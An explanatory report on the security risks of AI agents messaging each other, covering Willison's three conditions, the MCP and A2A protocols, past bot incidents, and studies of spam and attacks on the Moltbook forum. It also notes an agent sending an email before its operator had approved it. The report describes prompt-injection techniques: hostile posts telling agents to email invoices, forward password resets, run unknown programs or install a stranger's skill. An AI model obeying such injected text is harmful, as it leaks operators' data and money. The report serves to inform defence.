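# Risks of communication between autonomous AI agents with little human oversight

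## How does a message from one AI agent become an action by another?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment account so that it can carry out tasks over many steps with little instruction. Agents now read and answer each other's messages on forums built for them, in marketplaces, in the chat channels of software teams, and between the personal assistants of friends and relatives. An agent network is any setting in which agents run by different people, or separate copies of one agent, read and respond to each other's output. These networks carry risks because agents act on what they read. A message from one agent can lead another to make a payment from somebody else's account or delete a file from somebody else's computer, often without any person having read the message.

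### From chatbot to agent

If a user asks a chatbot to arrange a meeting, it lists the steps and the user has to carry them out. As Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". An agent carries out the steps itself. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct, a personal agent that he reached through WhatsApp and connected to his Gmail account. It watched flight prices, collected insurance quotes and contacted airlines about missing points. It also sent an email to a company's press representative while Bhatia was still working on the wording. Nothing bad came of it, but a chatbot could not have made that mistake because it cannot send anything.

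Bhatia is the operator in this case, the person or organisation that sets up an agent and on whose behalf it acts.

A tool is ordinary software that the model can trigger, although the model itself only produces text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format (the tool's name, plus details such as a recipient and a subject line), the program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

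A language model retains no memory from one session to the next, so the harness stores notes in files and feeds them back in later. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a site about running such agents, has the rule "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." According to *Agents Unleashed*, the developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in November 2025 to manage calendars, summarise emails and send reminders.

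A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to gain an ability. A heartbeat is a scheduled task that prompts an agent at fixed intervals to check messages and act on them. The heartbeat matters most for oversight because it lets the agent act without waiting for its operator to ask.

### One message, step by step

An operator might send a link to an OpenClaw agent that has access to their email and ask it to join Moltbook, a forum where agents post and people may only watch. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the instructions behind that link in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). Following them, the agent downloads the forum's skill, registers an account and adds an entry to its own list of periodic tasks, with little further work from the operator.

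A timer in the harness starts the model some hours later. In Willison's copy, from January 2026, the new entry applies whenever four hours have passed since the last visit. The version in *Molt Skills*, a listing in the ClawHub skills directory, sets the interval at 30 minutes. The entry directs the agent to fetch a second file of instructions from Moltbook's website and follow it. Because the agent fetches that file again each time, whoever controls the website can change what every subscribed agent does the next time it runs. Willison pointed out that this arrangement depends on the owner staying honest and the site staying secure.

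The fetched file instructs the agent to check its private messages and feed. According to the summary in Glama's *ollama preprompt*, a third-party developer's notes, the agent should also consider posting something, and should tell its human only about private messages that need approval, controversial mentions and account problems, not about routine replies.

The harness now combines the operator's standing instructions, the skill, the notes from memory, the current task and the posts, in that order, into one continuous text for the model to read. Suppose a stranger has written one of the posts as a hostile message, meaning one intended to make the agent that reads it act against its operator's interest. The stranger might write that every agent must confirm its account by emailing its operator's latest invoice to a certain address.

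The model continues the stream. It may produce a comment, a remark that the post looks like a fraud, or nothing of interest. It may also produce a request to search the inbox for invoices, followed by a request to send an email. If it does, the harness carries out both, since they have the same form as requests the operator would have wanted. The harness has no record of which sentence in the stream prompted them.

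Finally, the agent saves the time of its visit to memory, perhaps with a note that the account is confirmed and must be reconfirmed every month. When the agent wakes later, the note returns to the stream as part of the agent's own records, without the stranger's name on it. A post can therefore keep influencing an agent after a moderator has deleted it.

### Why a language model does not keep commands apart from material

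The weak point in this sequence is that a model receives its operator's instructions and outside content in a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the two as "glued together". Developers train models to follow instructions written in ordinary language, which makes the models useful but also means they tend to follow instructions wherever they appear in the stream. Developers also put labels around the operator's words and train models to give those words more weight. But the labels are themselves tokens, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that varies with the wording and that no part of the system guarantees.

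Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as material for its task but obeys as an instruction. Willison named it after SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never executes the contents. This doesn't work for a language model, which receives instructions and data in a single input. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that sells the model, whereas a prompt injection usually harms the agent's own user.

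The attack takes no technical skill. In Willison's example, an attacker sends a friendly email addressed to "Simon's assistant", claiming that Simon would like his password-reset emails forwarded to a new address and then deleted from his inbox. The email looks like a real request. This makes the problem harder in agent networks than on web pages, because an agent that coordinates with other agents has to act on some of their requests to be useful, while an agent that summarises a web page could in principle treat everything on it as text to summarise.

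Filters that detect hostile messages help less than their success rates suggest. Willison calls a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, 50 differently worded posts give the attacker a 92% chance of at least one success. In January 2026, Willison granted that models had become better at refusing hostile instructions, but he still judged them very far from guaranteed safe.

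Firm boundaries come from the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) gives the example of Meta's AI support assistant, which anyone could ask to send the password-reset email for any account to an address they chose. The assistant's tool accepted both the account and the address from the model. Hylak argues that if the harness had filled in the account itself, no wording could have made the trick work.

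### Willison's three conditions

Willison derived a test from this that an operator can apply without knowing anything about a model's training. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have influenced. Besides sending email, an agent can communicate with the outside by putting stolen data into the web address of an image it loads or a link it shows its user to click. Willison gave the example of a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, as a single tool that met all three conditions. It let an agent read private code as well as public bug reports, which anyone can file, and submit changes that made the private code visible.

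Removing any one of the three conditions blocks the theft. In an agent network, however, two of them are built in, because the agent reads what other people's agents write and sends replies to them. The remaining option is to remove its access to private data, but that access is what makes a personal assistant useful. Willison noticed OpenClaw users buying separate computers for their agents to protect their main machines, but then connecting those agents to their private email.

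The test covers only data theft. An agent with no access to secrets can still obey a message to delete files, spend money or flood a forum with advertisements. An agent that passes is safe from data theft, which is a serious harm, but its operator still has to consider what else its tools can do.

### Where agents meet

Agent networks differ in who can send messages to an agent and in how much private data the agent could expose. Open forums such as Moltbook accept messages from almost anyone, so the risk from untrusted content is greatest there, though in principle an agent needs little private data to take part.

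In a marketplace, the agents on the other side have interests opposed to the operator's, and the agents exchange money. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace for AI agents on 30 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026), agents there hire each other and settle the payments themselves, using technology that gives them digital wallets and lasting identities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run smaller markets among its own staff. In *Project Deal*, agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals in office chat channels, and the employees then met to swap the goods. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each offered a book and chatted briefly with Claude about their reading before an agent traded for them. After five minutes of chat, the agent's ranking of books agreed with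 its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The market's shortcomings came mostly from what the agents had not learned about their people, and much less from how they traded, so an agent can serve its operator poorly even without an attacker.

Personal assistants that contact other people's assistants are newer. Instinct, the agent that Bhatia used, has its own phone and computer. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Instinct agents can talk to one another to coordinate plans and exchange files. In early uses that Hylak collected from social media, one man had his Instinct ask his sister's for her Netflix code, and a woman had hers contact her boyfriend's to plan a surprise.

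Fixed permissions handle such requests badly. Hylak would like his roommate's agent to find out whether he has recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers come from the tool that lists his orders. A permission that only allows or blocks the tool cannot separate them, so the model must judge what to reveal, and that judgement can be manipulated. Hylak still thinks that several agents with separate duties are probably safer than the current practice of connecting one agent to everything. A therapy agent that cannot email a colleague cannot leak a secret to one directly, but it could pass the secret to another agent that has email, so the gain in safety depends on what the agents are allowed to tell each other.

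Shared workspaces let the agents of one team message each other. *Messaging for agents*, a page by the vendor TalkTo, advertises channels and direct chats in which one employee's coding agent can hand unfinished work to a colleague's agent, with the details in a shared file. Strangers have less access to these workspaces than to a forum. But the agents can change code and have good reason to act on what a colleague's agent sends, so a single misled agent is in a good position to mislead the others.

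### What the protocols do

Much of this traffic uses two protocols, which are agreed formats for messages between programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A company that wants agents to use its calendar or database offers it in the MCP format, and any agent that supports the format can connect. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of its abilities and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send tasks to that agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists it as an advantage that this happens "without a human brokering the handoff".

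MCP and A2A are both established by late 2026. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the revision of 28 July 2026 as the largest since the launch. It lets companies spread requests over many machines without keeping track of sessions, tightens login checks, and supports long jobs whose results an agent can collect later, even after a crash. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and the first stable version followed in March 2026. A2A joined MCP at the same foundation in August 2026. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it. On Huawei's devices, the built-in assistant Celia uses A2A to pass long tasks to agents inside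 apps. These accounts come from the projects' promoters, and the number of backers does not measure how many messages agents exchange.

Neither protocol removes the weakness of the single stream. A2A can deliver a task correctly, and its signed agent cards can help establish who sent it, but the receiving model still reads the task as text among other text. MCP may even increase the risk for careless users. Willison complains that it encourages people to combine tools from different sources, so a user can assemble all three of his conditions without noticing.

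### How much could people check?

Having a person read the messages first is the obvious remedy, but it would take a lot of time. Suppose that an agent wakes every 30 minutes, as in ClawHub's version of the heartbeat, and reads 15 posts each time, or 720 a day. At ten seconds a post, its operator would need two hours a day to read them all, which is probably more time than the agent saves. A thousand such agents would require 2,000 hours of human review a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. With a four-hour heartbeat, the total falls to 250 hours a day, which would still require more than 30 full-time reviewers for a rather small forum.

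This calculation overstates the moderator's work in one respect, because many agents read the same posts and a moderator could check each post once. Moltbook limits each agent to one post every half hour, according to Glama's notes. A thousand agents posting at that limit would produce 48,000 posts a day, which would take 133 hours to read. Checking comments too would outweigh the time saved, because each agent can comment every 20 seconds. A thousand agents could therefore write 4.3 million comments a day, which would take 12,000 hours to read. In practice, agents write far less than the limits allow, but an attacker could have its agents post at the full rate. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect agents in commerce to transact "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight" as well.

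People could instead check only the actions that are hard to undo. Bhatia did this after the premature email by telling Instinct to always ask his permission. But that instruction is just more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it. The harness can block every email or payment until a person approves it, but Hylak doubts that this will last because he expects so many permission requests that people will switch them off.

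## What went wrong when simpler bots met each other?

Simple programs, usually called bots, were reacting to each other's output with nobody checking long before anyone connected a language model to tools. They followed fixed rules and looked only for particular things, such as a rival's price or a broken link. These fixed rules let people work out later what had gone wrong, sometimes exactly. The best-documented cases come from Amazon's book listings, the US stock market and Wikipedia.

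### A textbook for $23.7 million

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, in the spring of 2011. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, starting at $1,730,045.91. The next day, each new copy cost nearly $2.8 million.

Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out both sellers' rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath evidently wanted to be just slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. If someone ordered, it would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed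 a price well above profnath's. Either rule would have made sense against a competitor with a fixed price.

When the two rules respond to each other, each full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of about 27%. A price of $100 becomes roughly $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after twenty and $23.4 million after 52, so at one round a day the climb takes less than eight weeks. The prices Eisen recorded fit this almost exactly. Starting from a copy he saw at $3,536,675.57, eight rounds of the formula give a price within about $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak.

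Prices in such a loop keep growing exactly when the product of the multipliers is greater than one. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17% would have pushed the price slowly towards zero. An upper limit in either program would have stopped the climb, but neither had one. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath had switched its old rule back on, the book would have passed its record price again in 51 days.

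Probably nobody lost much money, since a buyer at those prices is hard to imagine. The episode was also slow. The same 52 rounds would take 26 hours at one round every 30 minutes, the shorter of the two heartbeat intervals that Moltbook's instructions have used. Eisen and his friends began to think about how someone might exploit sellers whose next price they could predict to five significant digits.

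### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

Speed mattered much more on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and the market briefly lost $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, which is available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes that account at length and adds an analysis of the individual trades.

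The trouble started with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index and was then about $50,000. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly this would complete the order. This rule is reasonable as long as heavy trading means there are many buyers.

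High volume that day did not mean there were many willing buyers. Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which made up 29% of the day's volume of 5.1 million contracts, yet their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts. They resold contracts almost as fast as they bought them, and every resale added to the volume even though no long-term investor had bought the contract to hold. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A rule that ties sales to volume would then sell nearly eight times as fast, even if the number of willing buyers had not changed.

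In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), the SEC official who described the investigation, stressed that the order did its damage through other traders' reactions. Those reactions took a few minutes to spread. Because the program had no limit on price or time, it sold much faster than might be expected, and long-term buyers could not keep up. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost 5.1% in 13 minutes, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

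At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and over the next 23 minutes they rose by 6.4%, almost back to where they had started. The selling program sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, as prices rose.

The pause probably caused the recovery, given the timing, though a single crash cannot prove it. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses. But this pause covered only one market. Trading in individual shares then got worse, and more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Berman's team interviewed the firms that had withdrawn from trading. Many had been unsure whether the prices on their screens were real or a fault in the data, and their own safeguards had stopped their programs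 at different moments. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half stays seated, so nobody can see properly. The SEC then approved a trial in which all exchanges would stop trading a share at the same time if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. A marketplace for AI agents could adopt a similar rule.

Many people blamed the high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders behaved much the same on 6 May as on the three days before, reducing their holdings at about 0.5% a second on all four days. The study concludes that they did not cause the crash but made it worse, because trading habits that slightly speed up price changes in a calm market can amplify a fall when a very large seller arrives. This makes it hard to test automated traders before they are put to use, since a test of any of these programs on the three days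 before the crash would have found nothing alarming.

The SEC also took three months to assemble the share trading records it needed to find out what had happened, because each exchange kept its own records in its own format and nobody had a complete set.

### Were Wikipedia's bots fighting?

Wikipedia has used bots since its early years to fix links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive work. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted how often these bots reverted each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. A revert undoes a change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans three times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues blamed the fact that volunteers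 each ran their own bots with no formal way to coordinate.

The figure of 105 sounds worse than it is, because bots make far more edits than people do. In the study's data, about 0.2% of the English bots' edits reverted another bot, while 7.9% of human edits reverted another human. The larger problem is that a revert between bots may not be a disagreement at all.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, argued that when one bot undoes another's edit, the two usually aren't in conflict. One of their examples is a pair of bots that Tsvetkova's team had presented to journalists as opponents. Both repair redirects, which are pages that forward readers from an alternative title to the right article. In February 2009 a human editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by adding spaces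 around the dash in its title. A bot called Xqbot then pointed an old redirect at the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot pointed the redirect back. The database records this as one bot undoing another's work, but both were running the same code for the same purpose. The only disagreement was a minor one between the two editors over the title.

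To find out how common this was, Geiger and Halfaker collected about 562,000 reverts between bots on articles in seven languages up to 2016. In 94% of them, the reverted bot never reverted back on that page. They sorted the reverts using the short notes that bots leave with each edit, and checked random samples against the actual changes. Repairs to redirects and to links between language editions made up 95.8% of the total. At most 4% of the reverts could have been real conflicts, even if every unclassified revert was one. Counting only reverts between pairs of bots that had reverted each other repeatedly and fairly quickly gave about 0.5%.

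Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Halfaker was still on its staff. He had also criticised the original study months earlier in *Wikipedia bots fight*, a research roundup by Halfaker, Konieczny and Bayer (2017). So they were hardly neutral about whether Wikipedia managed its bots well. But they published their code and data, and the original study supports part of their case. Tsvetkova and colleagues had found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between languages, and thought the conflict had ended once a central database took over that job in 2013. On the main question, Geiger and Halfaker are much more convincing because they looked at what the bots were doing, while the earlier study only counted reverts.

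Some conflicts between bots were real. In July 2016 CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies of dead web links, developed a fault and began deleting parts of references instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put them back. The two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. CyberBot II kept labelling its deletions as rescued sources, so anyone who relied on those labels would have missed the fault. Another pair of bots made conflicting edits for two and a half years over a harmless detail of how to write links, until somebody pointed it out to the developer.

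Geiger and Halfaker found no real conflict that Wikipedia's volunteers had not already noticed and settled. They credit Wikipedia's rules for bots. A bot may edit articles only after a committee has approved it for a specific task. Each bot has a known operator, who must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. When several people reported CyberBot II, its developer switched it off, corrected the fault and started it again. Tsvetkova and colleagues also warned that Wikipedia is unusual because it is gated and monitored, so we can learn little from its record about places where anyone can run a bot anonymously.

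### From fixed rules to free text

Language-model agents can fall into the same loops whenever one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, two assistants that each reply to every message will go on until something outside the conversation stops them. Agents may also be more alike than they seem. After the Flash Crash, Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011) warned in *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, a review for the UK government, that the apparent variety among traders might prove illusory under stress. Agents with a thousand operators may well run on the same few models, and could then all misread a situation in the same way at the same time.

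In some respects agents should do better than the older bots. A language model is trained on enough text about books to recognize that a price of $23 million is odd, a check that the two Amazon sellers lacked. Agents can also ask each other why they are in conflict. Two Wikipedia bots kept moving the same pages between two categories because an administrator had updated the instructions for only one of them. A developer had to spot the problem and write to his counterpart, whereas two agents could in principle have resolved it in a few messages.

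But an agent that can be persuaded by a stranger's good reasons can also be persuaded by bad ones. Outsiders could influence profnath's program only by changing the rival price, and the worst possible result was a silly price for a book. Nothing written on bordeebook's page could have made the program send out its customer list, because it had no rule for reading the text and no way to send anything. An agent selling the same book might read the rival's description, answer buyers' questions and have access to its operator's email. A buyer could talk it into a lower price by claiming that the operator had already agreed to one, or into revealing earlier customers' details by claiming that a refund required them.

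The safeguards that worked on Wikipedia also work less well for agents that can be persuaded. The committee could approve a bot for one task because the bot would keep doing that task unless it had a fault, which a developer could find in the code and fix. An agent's task can change with the next message it reads, and if it does something harmful because of that message, there may be no faulty code to fix.

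## What happened on Moltbook, and how much of it was spam and fraud?

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, admitted almost any program that could send a web request, with no approval committee like the one Wikipedia has for bots. It opened on 28 January 2026, and within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, written manifestos against humanity and begun a private language. People had staged or prompted at least some of this. Most of the documented problems were more ordinary. About two posts in five were automated messages claiming units of a cryptocurrency token, and researchers classed between 1.5% and 7% of the material they examined as outright malicious.

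### The first week

Joining Moltbook took little effort. An agent registered itself with a single request that needed no password, and its owner then confirmed the account by email and with a post on X (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). Nothing stopped a script from repeating the first request. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports more than 150,000 registrations in the first 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million agents, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registrations in February at over two million.

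Matt Schlicht, the founder, said publicly that he had left all of the site's coding to AI. On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a key to the forum's database in the code sent to their browsers, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. Such keys are often public by design, because a properly configured database has separate rules about which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read and change everything.

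The researchers could read 1.5 million access tokens, each of which would have let them post as the agent it belonged to. They could also read 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of the conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's paid services, so the fault at Moltbook also exposed OpenAI accounts.

The ability to change records was more dangerous. Moltbook's first repairs blocked access to the sensitive tables, but Gal Nagli of Wiz was still able to rewrite a live post as a test. An attacker could have put a hostile message into a popular post in the same way, and thousands of agents might have read it on their next visit. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first made contact. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the same fault independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook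 Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the key before then, but some posts and votes from the first days may not have come from the accounts they appear under, which weakens every study of that period.

### How many agents were there?

Wiz's researchers found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 accounts each. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), Nagli said he could have registered a million agents in minutes. The 1.5 million was a count of registrations, so we can learn very little from it about how many agents took part. Li found 55,932 accounts that had posted or commented by 10 February, less than 4% of the claimed total. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had posted by 9 March.

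Zerhoudi's team also examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, found that all but eight controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. This differs sharply from Wiz's figure for owners, probably in part because a script could register an agent without anyone confirming it on X. But the conclusion about bot farms goes too far, because having one X account per agent does not prove that each agent had a different owner. The typical linked account had no followers, and 71% had neither a picture nor a description. Those accounts could belong to real people who rarely use X, but they could equally be throwaway accounts that one person opened to confirm many agents.

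### Who wrote the posts?

Li used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those under human influence. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may tell an agent to post at any time. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.0.

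The second figure covers only accounts that had posted at least five times, so it does not show that people were behind most of the accounts on Moltbook. Li could not classify the other 82%, and the accounts with irregular timing make up just under 10% of all the accounts in his data. He also had no set of accounts whose real operation he knew, so he could not measure how often the test was wrong.

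Li's test could be wrong quite often, because irregular timing has other causes. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, Moltbook changed its heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, for eight days at the old interval and five at the new one, would score about 1.2, high enough for the test to classify it as human-influenced even if nobody had touched it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March. The busiest had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so it was plainly a script. They included comments and used a lower threshold, so their numbers are not directly comparable with Li's, but they show that an automated account can have very irregular timing.

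Li relied mainly on an outage to confirm the test. After the database exposure, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's access token. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li took this to mean that owners who prompted their agents by hand had come back first. I would not put much weight on this experiment, because the paper is inconsistent about it. Li also writes that agents on the heartbeat resumed before their owners did, and that regular accounts reached their highest share, 47.9%, in the days after the restart. He dates the start of the outage to both 31 January and 1 February. Only the later date fits a gap of 44 hours, and even then his data include 101 comments from 2 February, when the forum should have been offline all day.

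Li also traced six themes that had made headlines to their first posts. The first posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion, came from accounts with irregular timing. He then compared how common each theme was before and after the outage. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%, and Li inferred that people had been sustaining the theme. But the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions suggested to agents, fell almost fourfold, more than Crustafarianism did, so a theme could evidently fade after the restart without people having been behind it.

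The direct evidence of human involvement is better. Wiz's researchers showed that a person could publish as an "agent" with a simple web request. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people also staged the famous post in which an agent called for a secret language. So people faked some of the most alarming material, but the share of ordinary posts that they wrote or prompted remains unknown.

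In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that activity on the forum also peaked during the North American and European business day, and inferred that most owners were running their agents interactively. A simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern is that OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, and many people switch their computers off. An agent that posted every half hour during an eight-hour workday, then stopped for 16 hours while the laptop was closed, would follow the same pattern. It would also score about 2.6 on Li's test, well inside the range he attributes to people.

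Who wrote a post matters less for safety than this dispute suggests. The security firm 10a Labs points out in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that a hostile instruction is just as dangerous to the agent reading it whether a person or another agent wrote it.

### Two posts in five

The largest block of content on Moltbook consisted of short, fixed-format messages claiming a token called CLAW. Each named the token and an amount, such as 100. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that automated messages of this type made up 64.1% of posts in the general section, which held 63.4% of all posts. That comes to about 533,000 messages, or 41% of the 1.3 million posts they collected. Moltbook's spam flag marked only 10% of posts, so it missed at least three quarters of these messages.

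Zhang and colleagues found one CLAW message posted 2,411 times under 136 names and called it the largest coordinated operation in their data. The posts may have been coordinated, but 136 unconnected owners could also have posted the same text because they all wanted the same token.

Zhang's team also searched more widely for Sybil accounts, which are accounts run by one party that pose as independent participants. They found that 3,734 of 27,269 agents (13.7%) showed at least one sign of coordination. Some of the cases are convincing, such as 141 accounts with the same name followed by different numbers. But the team also counted the 1,183 agents that had commented on their own posts, which is normal on a forum. Only 20 agents showed three or more signs. The 13.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many accounts were fake. It could be too high, but it could also be too low, because a careful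 operator would vary the names and wording.

The clearest spam was posted in bulk. On 31 January two linked accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. At Moltbook's limit of one post every half hour, an account would have needed 104 days to publish those 4,999 posts. Most of the 7,179 posts repeated a slogan that began "Karma for Karma". Another 1,884 contained a prompt injection disguised as a hidden system message, with fake commands to upvote and follow.

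Li counted 131,399 comments by four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, nearly all posted on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This suggests that the accounts shared a script, although their wording varied more than an ordinary account's did. Li puts their share at 32% of all comments, but he collected only 11.6% of those posted during the two weeks he studied, so their share of the whole forum could have been much smaller.

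### What the malicious posts asked for

10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts made between 28 January and 13 February. A language model sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then classified the harmful ones. It labelled 18.28% of all posts harmful: 12.88% as manipulative, 3.7% as toxic and 1.48% as malicious, with a few left unclassified. A security specialist reviewed the malicious posts by hand. The firm warns that the manipulative class probably includes too many posts, and its reviewers disagreed with the model most often about that class. The toxic and malicious classes together make up 5.2% of posts.

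The 3,378 malicious posts included some practical traps. One advertised a new skill and gave a command that would save a stranger's file in the agent's skills folder, where the agent could load it again later. Another invited agents to join a "Hospital" by running a command that would download an unknown program and run it on the owner's computer. A third offered free access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through somebody else's server, whose operator could have read everything the agent sent to the model and altered the replies. One account asked other agents for their secret keys.

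A few accounts were behind some of the largest scams. Two accounts posted the biggest group, fake trading signals, which made up about 6% of the malicious posts. Links to cryptocurrency scams, however, came from 112 accounts that posted about once each. These could belong to 112 separate scammers, or to someone using disposable accounts to avoid being blocked.

10a Labs measured what agents could have read but did not test whether they obeyed it. The security company Zenity took up that question in a field experiment. The links on the forum give some idea of the exposure. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 48% of the 971,325 links in posts and comments led to ClawHub, the skills directory. They treat ClawHub as part of Moltbook's own infrastructure and count this as a sign of a closed community. The links are more worrying for security, because Nolan reports that researchers had found 14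 fake skills on ClawHub within days, which posed as trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them.

Claims about leaked passwords and keys need more care. Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of text that looked like access keys. Zerhoudi's team tested the Amazon, Google, GitHub and Stripe keys it found, and none worked. Some may have been real keys that were later cancelled, but searching for text in the right format also picks up example keys and made-up ones.

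### Why the harm rates differ

The studies give very different figures for how much of Moltbook was harmful, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Language model, with expert review of malicious posts | 18.3% harmful, including 1.5% malicious |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments | Similarity to posts labelled earlier | 27.6% harmful, including 7.2% malicious |
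| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Keywords and text patterns | 28.7% of posts on safety themes; about 4% of all content flagged as attacks |

The 28.7% in the last row includes posts about consciousness, ethics and protection against attacks, so it doesn't measure harm. An agent that warned others about a scam would have added to it. The 4% is closer to what the other two studies measured, but pattern matching misclassifies some posts. Zhang's team gives a post about a fault in Moltbook's voting system as an example of prompt injection. The post was harmful because it included code for exploiting the fault, but it did not try to trick an agent into obeying it.

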